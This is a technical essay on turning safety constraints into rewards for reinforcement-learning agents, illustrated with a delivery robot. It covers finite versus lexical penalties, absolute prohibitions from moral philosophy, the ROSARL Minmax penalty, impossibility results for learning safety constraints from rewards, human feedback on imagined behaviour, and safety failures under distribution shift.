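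Under lexical ranking, any reduction in risk outweighs any loss of task reward. If the basement prevented only one accident in 100 million trips, the robot would still give up 5 points on every trip to use it. A finite penalty could produce the same choice, but it would have to exceed 500 million. Some finite penalty is large enough for any one environment with finitely many deterministic policies, but no single penalty works for every environment, because the difference in risk between policies can be arbitrarily small.

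Lexical ranking breaks the continuity axiom. Take three options, ranked from best to worst: a trip that earns 10 with a 1% risk of an accident, a trip that earns 6 with the same risk, and a certain accident. No gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If the gamble includes any chance of the certain accident, its total risk is above 1%, so it ranks below the middle option. Otherwise it is the same as the best option and ranks above the middle one. So no reward function can represent lexical ranking over all gambles, just as none can represent an absolute prohibition.

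The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* states continuity as the requirement that an impermissible option remain impermissible when the probabilities change very slightly. Lexical ranking violates this requirement. It makes a trip that earns 6 impermissible when an equally risky one earns 10, but the lower-paying trip becomes compulsory if its risk falls by one in a trillion.

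A robot that learns from experience needs several million trips on each route to tell a risk of 0.0100 from one of 0.0099, so it will seldom know the probabilities that precisely. With fewer trips, chance errors in its estimates decide which route ranks first, and the task reward has no influence.

Treating nearly equal risks as ties is an obvious remedy, but it can make the robot take a bigger risk when a route it wasn't using closes. Suppose the robot considers every route whose risk is within 0.1 percentage points of the safest, then picks the one with the highest task reward. It has three routes, with risks of 1.00%, 1.08% and 1.16% and rewards of 6, 7 and 8. It picks the middle route, because the riskiest one is outside the tolerance. If the safest route closes, the middle route becomes the safest available, the riskiest route comes within 0.1 points of it, and the robot switches to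 the riskiest. This breaks a principle that the encyclopedia calls contraction consistency, under which a permissible option stays permissible when other options disappear.

### Absolute prohibitions in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers face the same problem with theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. Anyone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person must decide how sure we have to be that the skier isn't innocent before we may shoot.

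Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. The first is that the prohibition covers every act with a nonzero probability of being the forbidden kind. Almost every act is then wrong, since almost any act might, for example, break a promise we have forgotten. The second is that the prohibition covers only acts that are certain to be of the forbidden kind. It then almost never applies, and the robot could use the corridor freely, since most trips go well.

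The remaining answer is to allow risks up to a threshold, but this causes a problem when risks are repeated. Suppose the robot must not do anything with more than a 2% chance of causing an accident. One trip by the long way is allowed, and so is another, whatever happens on the first. But three trips have a 2.97% chance of causing at least one accident, so the robot may make each trip but not all three. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of several acts is permissible whether or not we do the others, then doing them all is permissible.

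We could apply the threshold to the whole series instead. But over a thousand trips, the robot would need a risk of about 0.002% per trip, and no route is that safe. Huemer makes this objection with criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials they would almost certainly convict somebody innocent. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If a jury's past verdicts count, two juries with the same evidence may need different standards of proof. A designer with several robots would have to decide whether one robot's trips reduce the risk allowed for another's.

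Capping the risk to each individual avoids some of these problems, since a thousand trips may endanger a thousand different people slightly. But such a cap doesn't limit how many people get hurt. In Huemer's example, a 10% cap forbids a soldier to end a just war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but allows the soldier to end it by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people. Destroying the city is allowed because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

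Another way out is to forbid something the agent can be certain of avoiding. Some philosophers forbid intending harm to the innocent but not causing it as a side effect, on the grounds that people know their own intentions. A designer can similarly ban an action instead of an outcome. Although the robot can't be certain of avoiding accidents, it can be certain of never entering the corridor, and an ordinary penalty can enforce that ban. Huemer objects that the uncertainty returns if the forbidden act depends on a fact the agent doesn't know, such as whether the target is innocent. The rule "Never enter the corridor when somebody is in it" has this problem if the robot can't see round the corner. Banning all entry avoids the problem but also rules out harmless trips.

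### Ignoring very small risks

Lexical ranking would be less demanding if the robot could ignore tiny risks. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach defends lexical priorities by leaving outcomes below a certain probability out of the decision. Smith builds the same idea into the decision rule. The agent discards every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and then ranks its options lexically.

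Smith points out that the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the long way passes ten doorways, with a 0.1% chance of an accident at each, and the robot ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.5%. If the designer lists ten separate accidents, the robot ignores all of them and treats the long way as risk-free. If the designer lists "an accident" as one outcome, its probability is 1% and the robot takes it into account. Expected values don't have this problem, because ten penalties weighted by 0.1% add up to one penalty weighted by 1%.

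Smith decides which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. This may suit moral judgement, but a designer would need a way to measure abnormality, and an environment model provides only probabilities.

Thresholds can also seem arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive one from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. In Tarsney's example, you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If you made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If you did promise, going to the game is worth minus infinity and painting is worth plus infinity. Painting dominates exactly when the probability that you promised is at least 0.5, so nobody has to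 choose the threshold.

The argument doesn't settle the robot's choice. Suppose an accident is worth minus infinity. The corridor has a 70% chance of earning 10 and the long way has no chance, but the long way is more likely to earn at least 6, so neither dominates the other. The threshold in Tarsney's example depends on treating a kept promise as infinitely good, and an uneventful delivery isn't infinitely good.

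Huemer's own solution is to give a prohibited act a large finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the act occurs. For the robot, this is a finite penalty. Tarsney objects that such an approach gives up most of what was distinctive about duty-based moral theories. This objection is serious for someone who believes that no benefit could ever justify the act. It matters less to a designer, who needs the robot to choose well among the routes in one building and can set the penalty far above any reward the robot could get on those routes.

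### ROSARL and the Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for a penalty that minimises risk without requiring anyone to assign a numerical value to harm. It calls a policy safe if, from every state, the policy has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. This is weaker than the sense of "safe" used so far, because that lowest probability may be well above zero.

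In their setting, each episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state, and there is no discounting. They replace the reward for entering an unsafe state with a value that they call the Minmax penalty:

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of different policies, there is a state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

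The formula has the same form as the threshold for the delivery robot. The numerator estimates the most task reward a policy could gain by being unsafe, and the denominator is the smallest extra risk an unsafe policy could carry.

According to the paper's theorem, every optimal policy is safe in the paper's sense if the reward for unsafe states is below this value, and optimal policies are unsafe if the reward is above it. The first claim gives the designer a penalty that is large enough, but the second is wrong, as the paper's own example shows.

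In that example, called the chain-walk, the agent loses 1 point per step. It starts next to an unsafe state, and the safe goal is two steps away, beyond a middle state. A cautious first action leads to the middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. A reckless first action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p at each step and otherwise stays there.

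With p at 0, the cautious route costs 2 points, so the agent takes it only if the unsafe state is worth less than −2. The formula also gives −2. Now let p be 0.25. The diameter is 2, the controllability is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the formula gives −1 × 2 / 0.5 = −4. If r is the reward for the unsafe state, the two policies are worth

- cautious: 0.25r − 1.75
- reckless: 0.75r − 0.58

The cautious policy is better whenever r is below about −2.33. If r is −3, for instance, the cautious policy is worth −2.5 and the reckless one −2.83. According to the theorem, the optimal policy should be unsafe at −3, but it is safe. Even with the least favourable task rewards between −1 and 0, the cautious policy is better whenever r is below about −2.83.

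The controllability measure also has a problem when two different policies have the same failure probability from every state, because C is then 0 and the formula would divide by zero. Strictly, this happens in the chain-walk itself, because both actions do the same thing in the middle state. The paper avoids it by counting only the "relevant" policies. That is harmless when the actions are interchangeable, but a building may have two different routes that are equally safe. If the building is deterministic, two safe routes give a controllability of 0, although the paper says that a deterministic task has a controllability of 1.

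Counting only pairs with different failure probabilities would avoid dividing by zero, but the formula could still give far too large a penalty. Suppose the robot has only the corridor and the long way. The formula gives −4/0.29, or about −13.8, as the reward for a trip with an accident, though anything below −3.7 is enough. If we add a second corridor that also earns 10, with an accident probability of 0.3001, the two corridors differ by only 0.0001 and the formula gives −40,000. A reward just below −3.7 would still keep the robot out of both, because the penalty needed depends on how much riskier each policy is than the safest one, not on how much two dangerous policies differ.

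Later versions no longer claim exactness. The 2024 version of *ROSARL* defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. It uses diameter and controllability only to bound this penalty from above and below, and proves that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. The chain-walk result fits this version, since −4 can be a lower bound on a value of about −2.83.

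### Learning the penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also give a simple algorithm that needs no model of the environment. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. The algorithm leaves out controllability, but the 2023 paper argues that the penalty will still grow in a random environment because each accident lowers the agent's estimates.

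The algorithm was tested on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal worth 1 without falling into lava. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. The results were averaged over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

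As the agent's movements became more random, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, but the failure rate still rose. The agent started next to the lava, so some falls were unavoidable. A high failure rate here doesn't mean the penalty was too small, and raising the penalty further wouldn't help.

In a harder test, a simulated robot drove to a series of goals among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. The learned penalty was compared over ten runs with an ordinary learning algorithm and two algorithms for constrained problems, each set to a cost limit of zero. With those three algorithms, the robot kept colliding fairly often. With the learned penalty, it collided far less often but also earned less task reward.

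These results support the algorithm but don't test the theorem, since the algorithm doesn't use the theorem's formula. The algorithm may also be unstable. Suppose the agent keeps visiting a state from which failure is certain. The estimated value of that state falls towards the current penalty. If the highest estimated value is positive, subtracting it gives an even larger penalty, and the state's value falls again. The rule doesn't limit this process. A designer could cap the penalty, but then enough reward could again outweigh the harm.

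The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents the method mainly as a practical algorithm. The algorithm uses the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values as the penalty, works with any base learning algorithm, and adds no settings to tune.

So far, all accidents count as equally bad. The 2023 paper suggests scaling the penalty to the severity of the accident, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. Without this distinction, a robot that minimises its total accident probability would prefer a 1% chance of hitting a person to a 2% chance of knocking over a shelf. Lexical ranking can also make the distinction, by comparing the risk to people first, then the risk to shelves, and then task reward. But the robot would then knock over any number of shelves to reduce the risk to people even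 slightly.

### Agents that rule nothing out

Unavoidable risk can come from the agent's beliefs as well as from the building. Some theoretical agents start with a prior that gives every computable environment some weight. A common choice is to give a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to an environment that a program of n bits can simulate, so simpler environments get more weight.

Under such a prior, every finite history is reachable, because for any sequence of observations, some program with positive weight produces that sequence whatever the agent does. The forward search therefore lists every finite history, including those in which the robot takes the long way and hits somebody at every step. If the constraint concerns what the robot observes, no policy is safe and the viability kernel is empty. A constraint on the robot's own actions can still have safe policies, because the robot chooses its actions.

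Lexical ranking works badly for this agent because two routes will hardly ever have exactly equal risks. Some strange environment makes one of them slightly more dangerous, so the robot would choose its route by comparing the weights of far-fetched environments, and the task reward would rarely matter.

Finite penalties still work if the total penalty has an upper limit, but not if it can grow without limit. Suppose the penalty is 20 for each person hurt, and the next step hurts 2 people in the first environment, 2² = 4 in the second, 2⁴ = 16 in the third, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in the fourth, and so on, each number being 2 to the power of the one before. The fifth number has 19,729 digits. A program can describe the kth environment with a fixed set of instructions and the number k, so the environment's weight shrinks no faster than about 1/k². The number of people hurt grows far faster than k², so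 the weighted penalties grow without limit.

The contributions to the expected penalty therefore grow, so their sum is infinite. Peter de Blanc develops a general version of this kind of argument in his work on the convergence of expected utility. These environments hurt the same number of people whichever route the robot takes, so they give it no reason to prefer either route. But they make both routes worth minus infinity, just as an infinite penalty does. If task rewards are also unbounded, the calculation can become infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

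Capping the total penalty makes the expected values finite again, but it also makes the agent indifferent to any harm beyond the cap. If the penalty is capped at a million, hurting 50,000 people counts the same as hurting 50 million.

A large but bounded penalty can be useful even if the agent never receives it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, study an agent whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has earned high rewards for a while, it becomes wary of new schemes that might plausibly lead to −L. For example, suppose that familiar behaviour earns 0.9, and the agent estimates that a new scheme has a one in a thousand chance of earning −L and otherwise earns 1. The agent avoids the scheme if L is greater than 99. Their design also hands control to a safe mentor whenever the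 agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

This is consistent with the earlier result that rewards on unreachable histories change nothing, because the agent chooses its actions using its model. The reward of −L is reachable in that model, though not in the true environment.

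## When the transition probabilities are unknown or wrong

So far, we have mostly assumed that the designer knows the transition probabilities. In practice, designers often estimate them from trials. Zero is the hardest probability to estimate, because a set of trials can contain no accidents even when an accident is possible but rare.

### A zero that is really a small number

Suppose the delivery robot parks on a slope between trips. In the designer's model the brakes always hold, but in reality they slip with a small probability δ at each step, and the robot then rolls into somebody. The chance that it has hit nobody after t steps is (1 − δ)ᵗ. This stays at 1 if δ is 0, as in the designer's model, but shrinks towards 0 for any positive δ, so a robot that stays parked for ever is certain to hit somebody.

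| Chance of a slip per step | Chance of no slip in 10,000 trials | Chance of an accident within a million steps | Chance of an accident ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | Almost 1 | 1 |

If a slip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in each trial, the probability of not seeing it in 10,000 trials is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. More trials would probably reveal it, but they could still miss a rarer one. To reduce the chance of missing an event of probability p to m, the designer needs at least ln(m)/ln(1 − p) trials. For a 1% chance of missing the slip, that is about 46,000 trials if its probability is 1 in 10,000, and about 4.6 million if it is 1 in a million. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) use this formula to decide when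 an agent that seems stuck in a group of states really can't leave.

A false zero also removes histories from the forward search's list, so the designer may leave out a penalty that the robot needs.

### Translating a constraint without knowing the probabilities

Alur and colleagues ask what a reward function can do if the designer knows the states, the actions, the starting state and which states are unsafe, but not the transition probabilities. They define a translation as a procedure that turns this information into a reward function. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever the true probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward also has the highest achievable probability of satisfying the constraint.

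They prove that no such translation into discounted rewards exists, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Their proof is for reaching a target state, and they note that it adapts easily to safety. The following example is a version for safety.

Suppose the robot must choose one of two bays and park there for ever.

- The walled bay is completely safe once the robot is inside. To get there, the robot has to cross a busy aisle, where it hits somebody half the time.
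- The sloping bay is easy to reach, but the brakes slip there with probability δ at each step.

If δ is 0, the sloping bay is safe with probability 1, so the reward function must make it worth more than the walled bay. If δ is positive, however small, a robot in the sloping bay eventually hits somebody, so the walled bay must be worth more. But the designer has to fix the rewards and the discount factor without knowing δ. The discounted return of the sloping bay changes only gradually as δ grows, because when δ is tiny, the first slip probably comes so late that discounting makes its effect negligible. So if the sloping bay is worth more at δ = 0, it is still worth more at some small positive δ, where the robot ought to choose the walled bay.

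Raising the penalty doesn't help. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of P for hitting somebody and no other reward, the walled bay is worth −0.5P. At a slip probability δ of 1 in a million, the sloping bay is worth about −0.0001P. A larger P multiplies both values by the same factor, so the robot still chooses the sloping bay whenever δ is below about 1%.

Most owners would probably agree with the robot's choice. If each step lasts an hour, a slip with a one-in-a-million chance per step takes 114 years to happen on average, and it seems perverse to accept an even chance of injuring somebody today to avoid it. So part of the problem is the objective, which counts an accident in the distant future as heavily as one today.

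Rewards averaged over an unlimited future can match this objective exactly. The designer gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on. The long-run average is 1 for a history that stays safe forever and 0 for any other, so its expected value is the probability of staying safe. Alur and colleagues show that this works for safety constraints whatever the transition probabilities are. This expected value is 0.5 for the walled bay. For the sloping bay, it is 1 if δ is 0 and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later extended the result to every rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The extension uses reward machines to give the reward a finite memory.

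A discounted reward can also enforce safety if the designer knows that some safe policy exists and doesn't care about any task. Subtracting 1 for each violation is enough, because safe policies have a return of 0 and all others have a negative return, whatever the transition probabilities. The impossibility proof for safety therefore needs an environment where some risk is unavoidable, such as the two bays with a positive δ. This result has limited practical use because most designers do care about a task and most agents are only nearly optimal.

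### Why a nearly optimal policy may be certain to fail

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for hitting somebody and 0 otherwise. It parks safely for 1,000 steps, then drives into a person on purpose. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is −0.99^1,000, or about −0.00004. This is almost the best possible return, 0, even though the policy is certain to violate the constraint.

Alur and colleagues call a reduction from constraints to rewards robust if, for every tolerance ε on the probability of satisfying the constraint, there is a tolerance ε′ on the return such that any policy within ε′ of the best return is within ε of the best achievable probability.

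They also let the designer modify the environment, for example by adding memory to the state or by ending episodes at random. The only requirement is that a program can simulate the modified environment by taking at most one step in the real one at a time, without knowing its probabilities. The two bays show why no robust reduction from safety to discounted reward exists, even with this freedom:

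1. Take one building where δ is 0 and another where δ is tiny but positive. The designer can't tell them apart in advance, so both get the same rewards and the same modifications. The modified environments still differ by at most δ in any transition probability.
2. Discounted returns hardly change when the transition probabilities hardly change. A policy that is optimal for the rewards in the building with slips is therefore nearly optimal for them in the building without slips.
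3. If the reduction is robust, this policy must also be nearly the safest one in the building without slips.
4. But a robust reduction also preserves optimality, so in the building with slips the policy must choose the walled bay. In the building without slips, that gives a probability of safety of 0.5, when the sloping bay would give 1.

The gap is even wider in the paper's example, where the safest policy for the slightly altered environment is certain to violate the constraint in the original one. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust reduction could exist if each simulated step could use an unlimited number of real steps.

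### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

A learner might avoid rewards altogether and estimate directly which policy is safest. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a guarantee called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, then calculates a number N from these and the size of the problem, without using the unknown transition probabilities. With at least the chosen confidence, the algorithm outputs at most N policies that are worse than optimal by more than the tolerance, however long it runs.

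Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has this guarantee for safety constraints. Suppose there are two bays, north and south. In building A, the brakes always hold in the north bay and slip with probability δ in the south bay. In building B, the reverse is true. A good policy is one that stays safe with probability above one half. To be good in building A, a policy must park for ever in the north bay with probability above one half, and to be good in building B, it must do the same in the south bay. No policy can be good for both.

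Suppose an algorithm outputs a policy after every step and, with probability at least 0.9, outputs no more than 1,000 bad ones. If δ is 1 in 19,000, the chance of no slip in the first 2,001 steps is just over 0.9. In each building, the probability that no slip occurs and the algorithm meets its guarantee is therefore at least 0.8. Without a slip, the two buildings produce identical experience, so the algorithm can't respond to them differently. At least 1,001 of its first 2,001 policies would have to be good for building A with probability at least 0.8, and at least 1,001 would have to be good for building B with probability at least 0.8. Both would sometimes have to happen together, which is impossible because at least one policy would then be good for both buildings. If the guarantee allowed a million bad policies instead of 1,000, a smaller δ would rule it out in the same way.

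A concurrent paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), shows exactly which LTL rules are learnable in this sense. A rule is learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a history satisfies it. "Hit nobody in the first 100 steps" is learnable, but "never hit anybody" isn't. Alur and colleagues' proof shows that there is at least one safety constraint that no learner can learn, while this theorem applies to each LTL rule separately. It also holds for a learner that can test any action in any state on demand.

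The argument again involves two environments that look the same until a rare event happens. A learner that hasn't seen the event can only guess between them. To be wrong with probability at most f, a learner needs at least ln(2f)/ln(1 − p) trials, where p is the probability of the event in each trial. For f = 0.1 and p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 16,000 trials, and the number grows without limit as p approaches zero.

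Yang and colleagues also ran 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms in small environments where the agent had to reach a particular state. When they lowered the probability of the crucial transition in one environment from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for reliable success rose steeply, as it did in their other tests. The theorem applies equally to objectives that require avoiding a state.

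### What restores the guarantees

The jump disappears if the constraint has to hold only over a finite horizon of H steps, because a slip probability of δ per step then raises the chance of a violation by at most Hδ. If a robot will be scrapped after 10,000 steps, missing a one-in-a-million chance of a slip per step adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar bound for an agent whose surroundings change after training. If the transition probabilities and safety costs change smoothly with the conditions, the probability of entering an unsafe state rises at most in proportion to the size of the change. The constant in such a bound can be large. For the parked robot it is H, which has no limit if the robot stays there forever. Learning also gets harder as the horizon grows, since Yang and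 colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples includes a term that grows as H⁴.

Another remedy is to know the smallest positive transition probability. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, the chance that a possible slip never appears in 10,000 trials is only about 0.00005. Seeing no slips in those trials is then strong evidence that the probability of a slip is zero. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) traces the negative results mainly to the lack of this number. It may be easy to obtain for a simulator, but it is much harder to justify for brakes that wear out.

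Knowing which transitions are possible also helps, even without their probabilities. A designer who knows that brakes can slip doesn't have to learn it from trials. For a "never" constraint, a list of possible transitions is enough to find the viability kernel and the actions that keep the robot safe. Alur and colleagues cite a learning algorithm that uses such a list to get a PAC guarantee for LTL rules in general.

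Without any of this knowledge, a learner can still find the right policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the first proof of this for LTL, by solving a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. Palasamudram and colleagues get a stronger result for reaching a target, which is also the central step in solving other LTL problems. At stage k, their algorithm assumes the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, collects enough samples for that assumption, and sets both its tolerance and its allowed probability of failure to 1/2ᵏ. If the true smallest probability is 1 in 10,000, the assumption becomes valid at stage 14. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The allowed failure probabilities add up to a finite total, so with probability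 one only finitely many stages fail.

The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that point. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies typically settled at stage 2. In one of these benchmarks, the upper and lower bounds on the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had the right policy long before the bounds could have confirmed it. The algorithm also learns by trying actions at random in a simulator that it can reset. That is a reasonable way to find a safe policy, but it would be dangerous in a real building.

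### Why the penalty thresholds still hold

These results are consistent with the earlier theorems, which say that a finite penalty is enough when a safe policy exists. In those theorems, the designer chooses the penalty for one particular environment. No single penalty works for every environment, because the accident can be arbitrarily improbable. Suppose a designer assumes that one corridor trip in 10,000 ends in an accident and sets the penalty at 50,000. If the true figure is one in a million, the average penalty is only 0.05 per trip, and the robot uses the corridor every time.

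The sloping bay also falls outside the theorems in *Safe Value Functions* and the work of Thomas and colleagues. Those theorems require unavoidable failure to happen within some time limit, but in the sloping bay a smaller δ can delay the accident for as long as we like.

A designer who knows the smallest transition probability can again calculate a large enough penalty. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and one unlucky step causes an accident, a penalty of more than 4,000 outweighs a gain of 4. If an accident takes two unlucky steps in a row, its probability may be as low as 1 in a million, so the penalty must exceed 4 million.

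### The roof door

The designer has put no penalty on roof trips because they think the roof door is always locked. Suppose the robot believes the door is open with probability u and has to choose a route before it can see whether it is. Trying the door is worth 12u and the long way is worth 6, so the robot prefers the roof when u is greater than 1/2.

| Robot's probability that the door is open | Trying the door, no penalty | Trying the door, penalty of 7 for crossing the roof | Long way |
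|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 6 |

A much smaller probability is enough if a failed attempt reduces the reward only slightly. Suppose a robot that finds the door locked can turn back and take the long way, earning 5.5 because of the delay. Trying the door is then worth 12u + 5.5(1 − u), which is more than 6 whenever u is above 1 in 13.

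A penalty of 7 keeps the robot off the roof in either case, whatever it believes about the door. The designer doesn't need to know u, because the robot gets the reward of 12 only by crossing the roof, and it always incurs the penalty when it does. A smaller u makes the reward and the penalty rarer together. In the corridor, the robot earns its 10 whether or not there is an accident, so a rarer accident needs a larger penalty. A penalty of more than 4 for entering the corridor, instead of one for accidents, would be as dependable as the roof penalty. It would also stop a robot with a camera from using the corridor when it could see that the trip would go well.

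Adding the roof penalty would have lost the designer nothing, even if the door really were always locked.

### Planning in a model and learning by trial

The robot's response to the door depends on how it makes decisions. A robot that plans uses its own model to calculate the value of each route, so the designer's belief that the door is locked doesn't affect its choice unless the robot shares that belief. It may go over the roof on its first trip, without having tried the door before.

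For example, suppose the robot starts by treating every rate at which the door might be open as equally likely. The door then has an even chance of being open on the next trip, so trying it is worth 6. If the robot sees the door open once, the probability rises to 2/3 and trying it is worth 8. If it sees the door locked instead, the probability falls to 1/3 and trying it is worth 4. An agent whose prior rules nothing out always assigns some probability to the door being open, so the designer can't rely on it to treat reaching the roof as impossible.

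Planning also has the advantage that, if the robot knows the reward function, a penalty on roof trips can deter it before it has ever incurred one.

A robot that learns only by trial has no model, so it estimates the value of each route from the rewards it has received. If the door is locked the first few times, the robot learns that trying the roof earns nothing and mostly stops trying it. But it can't learn from a penalty it has never received. Suppose somebody props the door open on one trip in a hundred, and the robot explores by trying the roof on a random 1% of its trips. It then crosses the roof on one trip in 10,000 on average. After 10,000 trips, there is a 0.37 chance that it has never received the roof penalty. Otherwise, it has already broken the constraint at least once.

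### How a penalty reaches the learner

A penalty on a history can affect training in three ways. The agent may experience that history, simulate it with a model, or generalise from penalties on similar histories.

When violations are rare, estimates learned from experience are noisy. Suppose one corridor trip in 10,000 ends in an accident, and the penalty is 50,000. The average penalty is 5 per trip, more than the corridor's gain of 4, so an optimal robot takes the long way. But a batch of 1,000 corridor trips has about a 90% chance of containing no accident. The learning algorithm then estimates that the corridor is worth 10 and makes the robot use it more. A batch with one accident gives an estimate of −40 instead. It takes many batches to get close to the true value of 5. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) similarly describes penalties in robot navigation as "only an indirect learning signal"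 and adds that they don't ensure that each action the robot takes is safe.

Imagined histories can give the agent examples it has never encountered. The learning method for reward machines does this by working out what a step would have earned in another machine state, and Thomas and colleagues' program does it by predicting ten steps ahead. However, a model trained on clean trips may predict only clean trips. If it assigns zero probability to slipping brakes, the agent will never imagine a slip, and the penalty for one will have no effect.

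Generalisation is the least predictable of the three. A neural network that has received penalties for entering two forbidden rooms might avoid a third, or it might treat the third as an ordinary room. Even if the reward function assigns the right penalty to the third room, that penalty may not affect which of these the network learns.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

Sometimes the designer can't write down which histories are bad but would recognise one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that shows people imagined behaviour and learns a reward function from their judgements. It works as follows:

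1. The program collects data from the training environment, in the experiments by acting at random. It uses the data to train a model of how the environment starts and how it responds to actions.
2. It uses the model to invent trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. It trains several neural networks on the labels. Their average prediction becomes the learned reward.
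4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied, then deploys an agent that plans using the learned reward and the model.

The program looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree most, and for trajectories that differ most from those the person has already labelled. It also looks for trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the networks have mistaken for good, and those with the lowest, which add examples of danger that an agent would rarely encounter.

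In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left corner, so it rarely came near the trap. In the test it started in the upper right corner and had to get round the trap. Two comparison methods used feedback only on behaviour the agent had produced in training. Their reward models never learned that the trap was dangerous, and wrongly predicted high reward up and to the right of the goal, towards the trap. Their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

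The useful questions were about positions that the agent would rarely have reached in training. The program could ask about them because the researchers let it invent states without requiring a realistic path to them. But in a car racing game with images, the program worked best when it asked only about trajectories that were possible under its model. The researchers suggest that people find unrealistic images harder to judge. A designer therefore has to choose between questions that cover more situations and questions that people can answer reliably.

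These results come from simulated users who always applied the correct reward function, and each setting had only three training runs. The claim that the method learns about danger safely also needs qualifying, because although labelling imagined trajectories harms nobody, the random actions in step 1 may enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that one model can serve many later tasks, so these actions need not be repeated for each task, and that the program could instead learn its model from safe demonstrations or records of past failures.

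For the delivery robot, the program could ask the owner about a trip over the roof even if the door had been locked throughout training. The owner's answer would supply the missing penalty, and any penalty above 6 works, whatever the chance that the door is open. Asking helps less with the brakes. The owner can say that rolling into somebody is bad, but not how often the brakes slip, so the right penalty remains unknown.

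### Violations outside the training conditions

Even a well-trained policy may fail when the transition probabilities change. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this on simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommended insulin doses and meals to keep a patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. They used each of eight safe learning algorithms to train a separate policy for each of nine patient groups, defined by age and type of treatment. Each policy was trained on one patient and then tested on nine others from the same group. The patients differed in ways the agent couldn't observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

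Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients in the target range for 83% to 89% of the time on average, above the 80% that the researchers wanted. On unseen patients, all seven fell to between 74% and 78%, and a clinical risk index that was supposed to stay below 5 rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm kept patients in range less than 40% of the time even in training, so we can learn little from it about the effect of switching to new patients. One of the seven, RCPO, subtracts a penalty for safety violations from the reward, and its time in range fell from 83% to 74%, much like the others.

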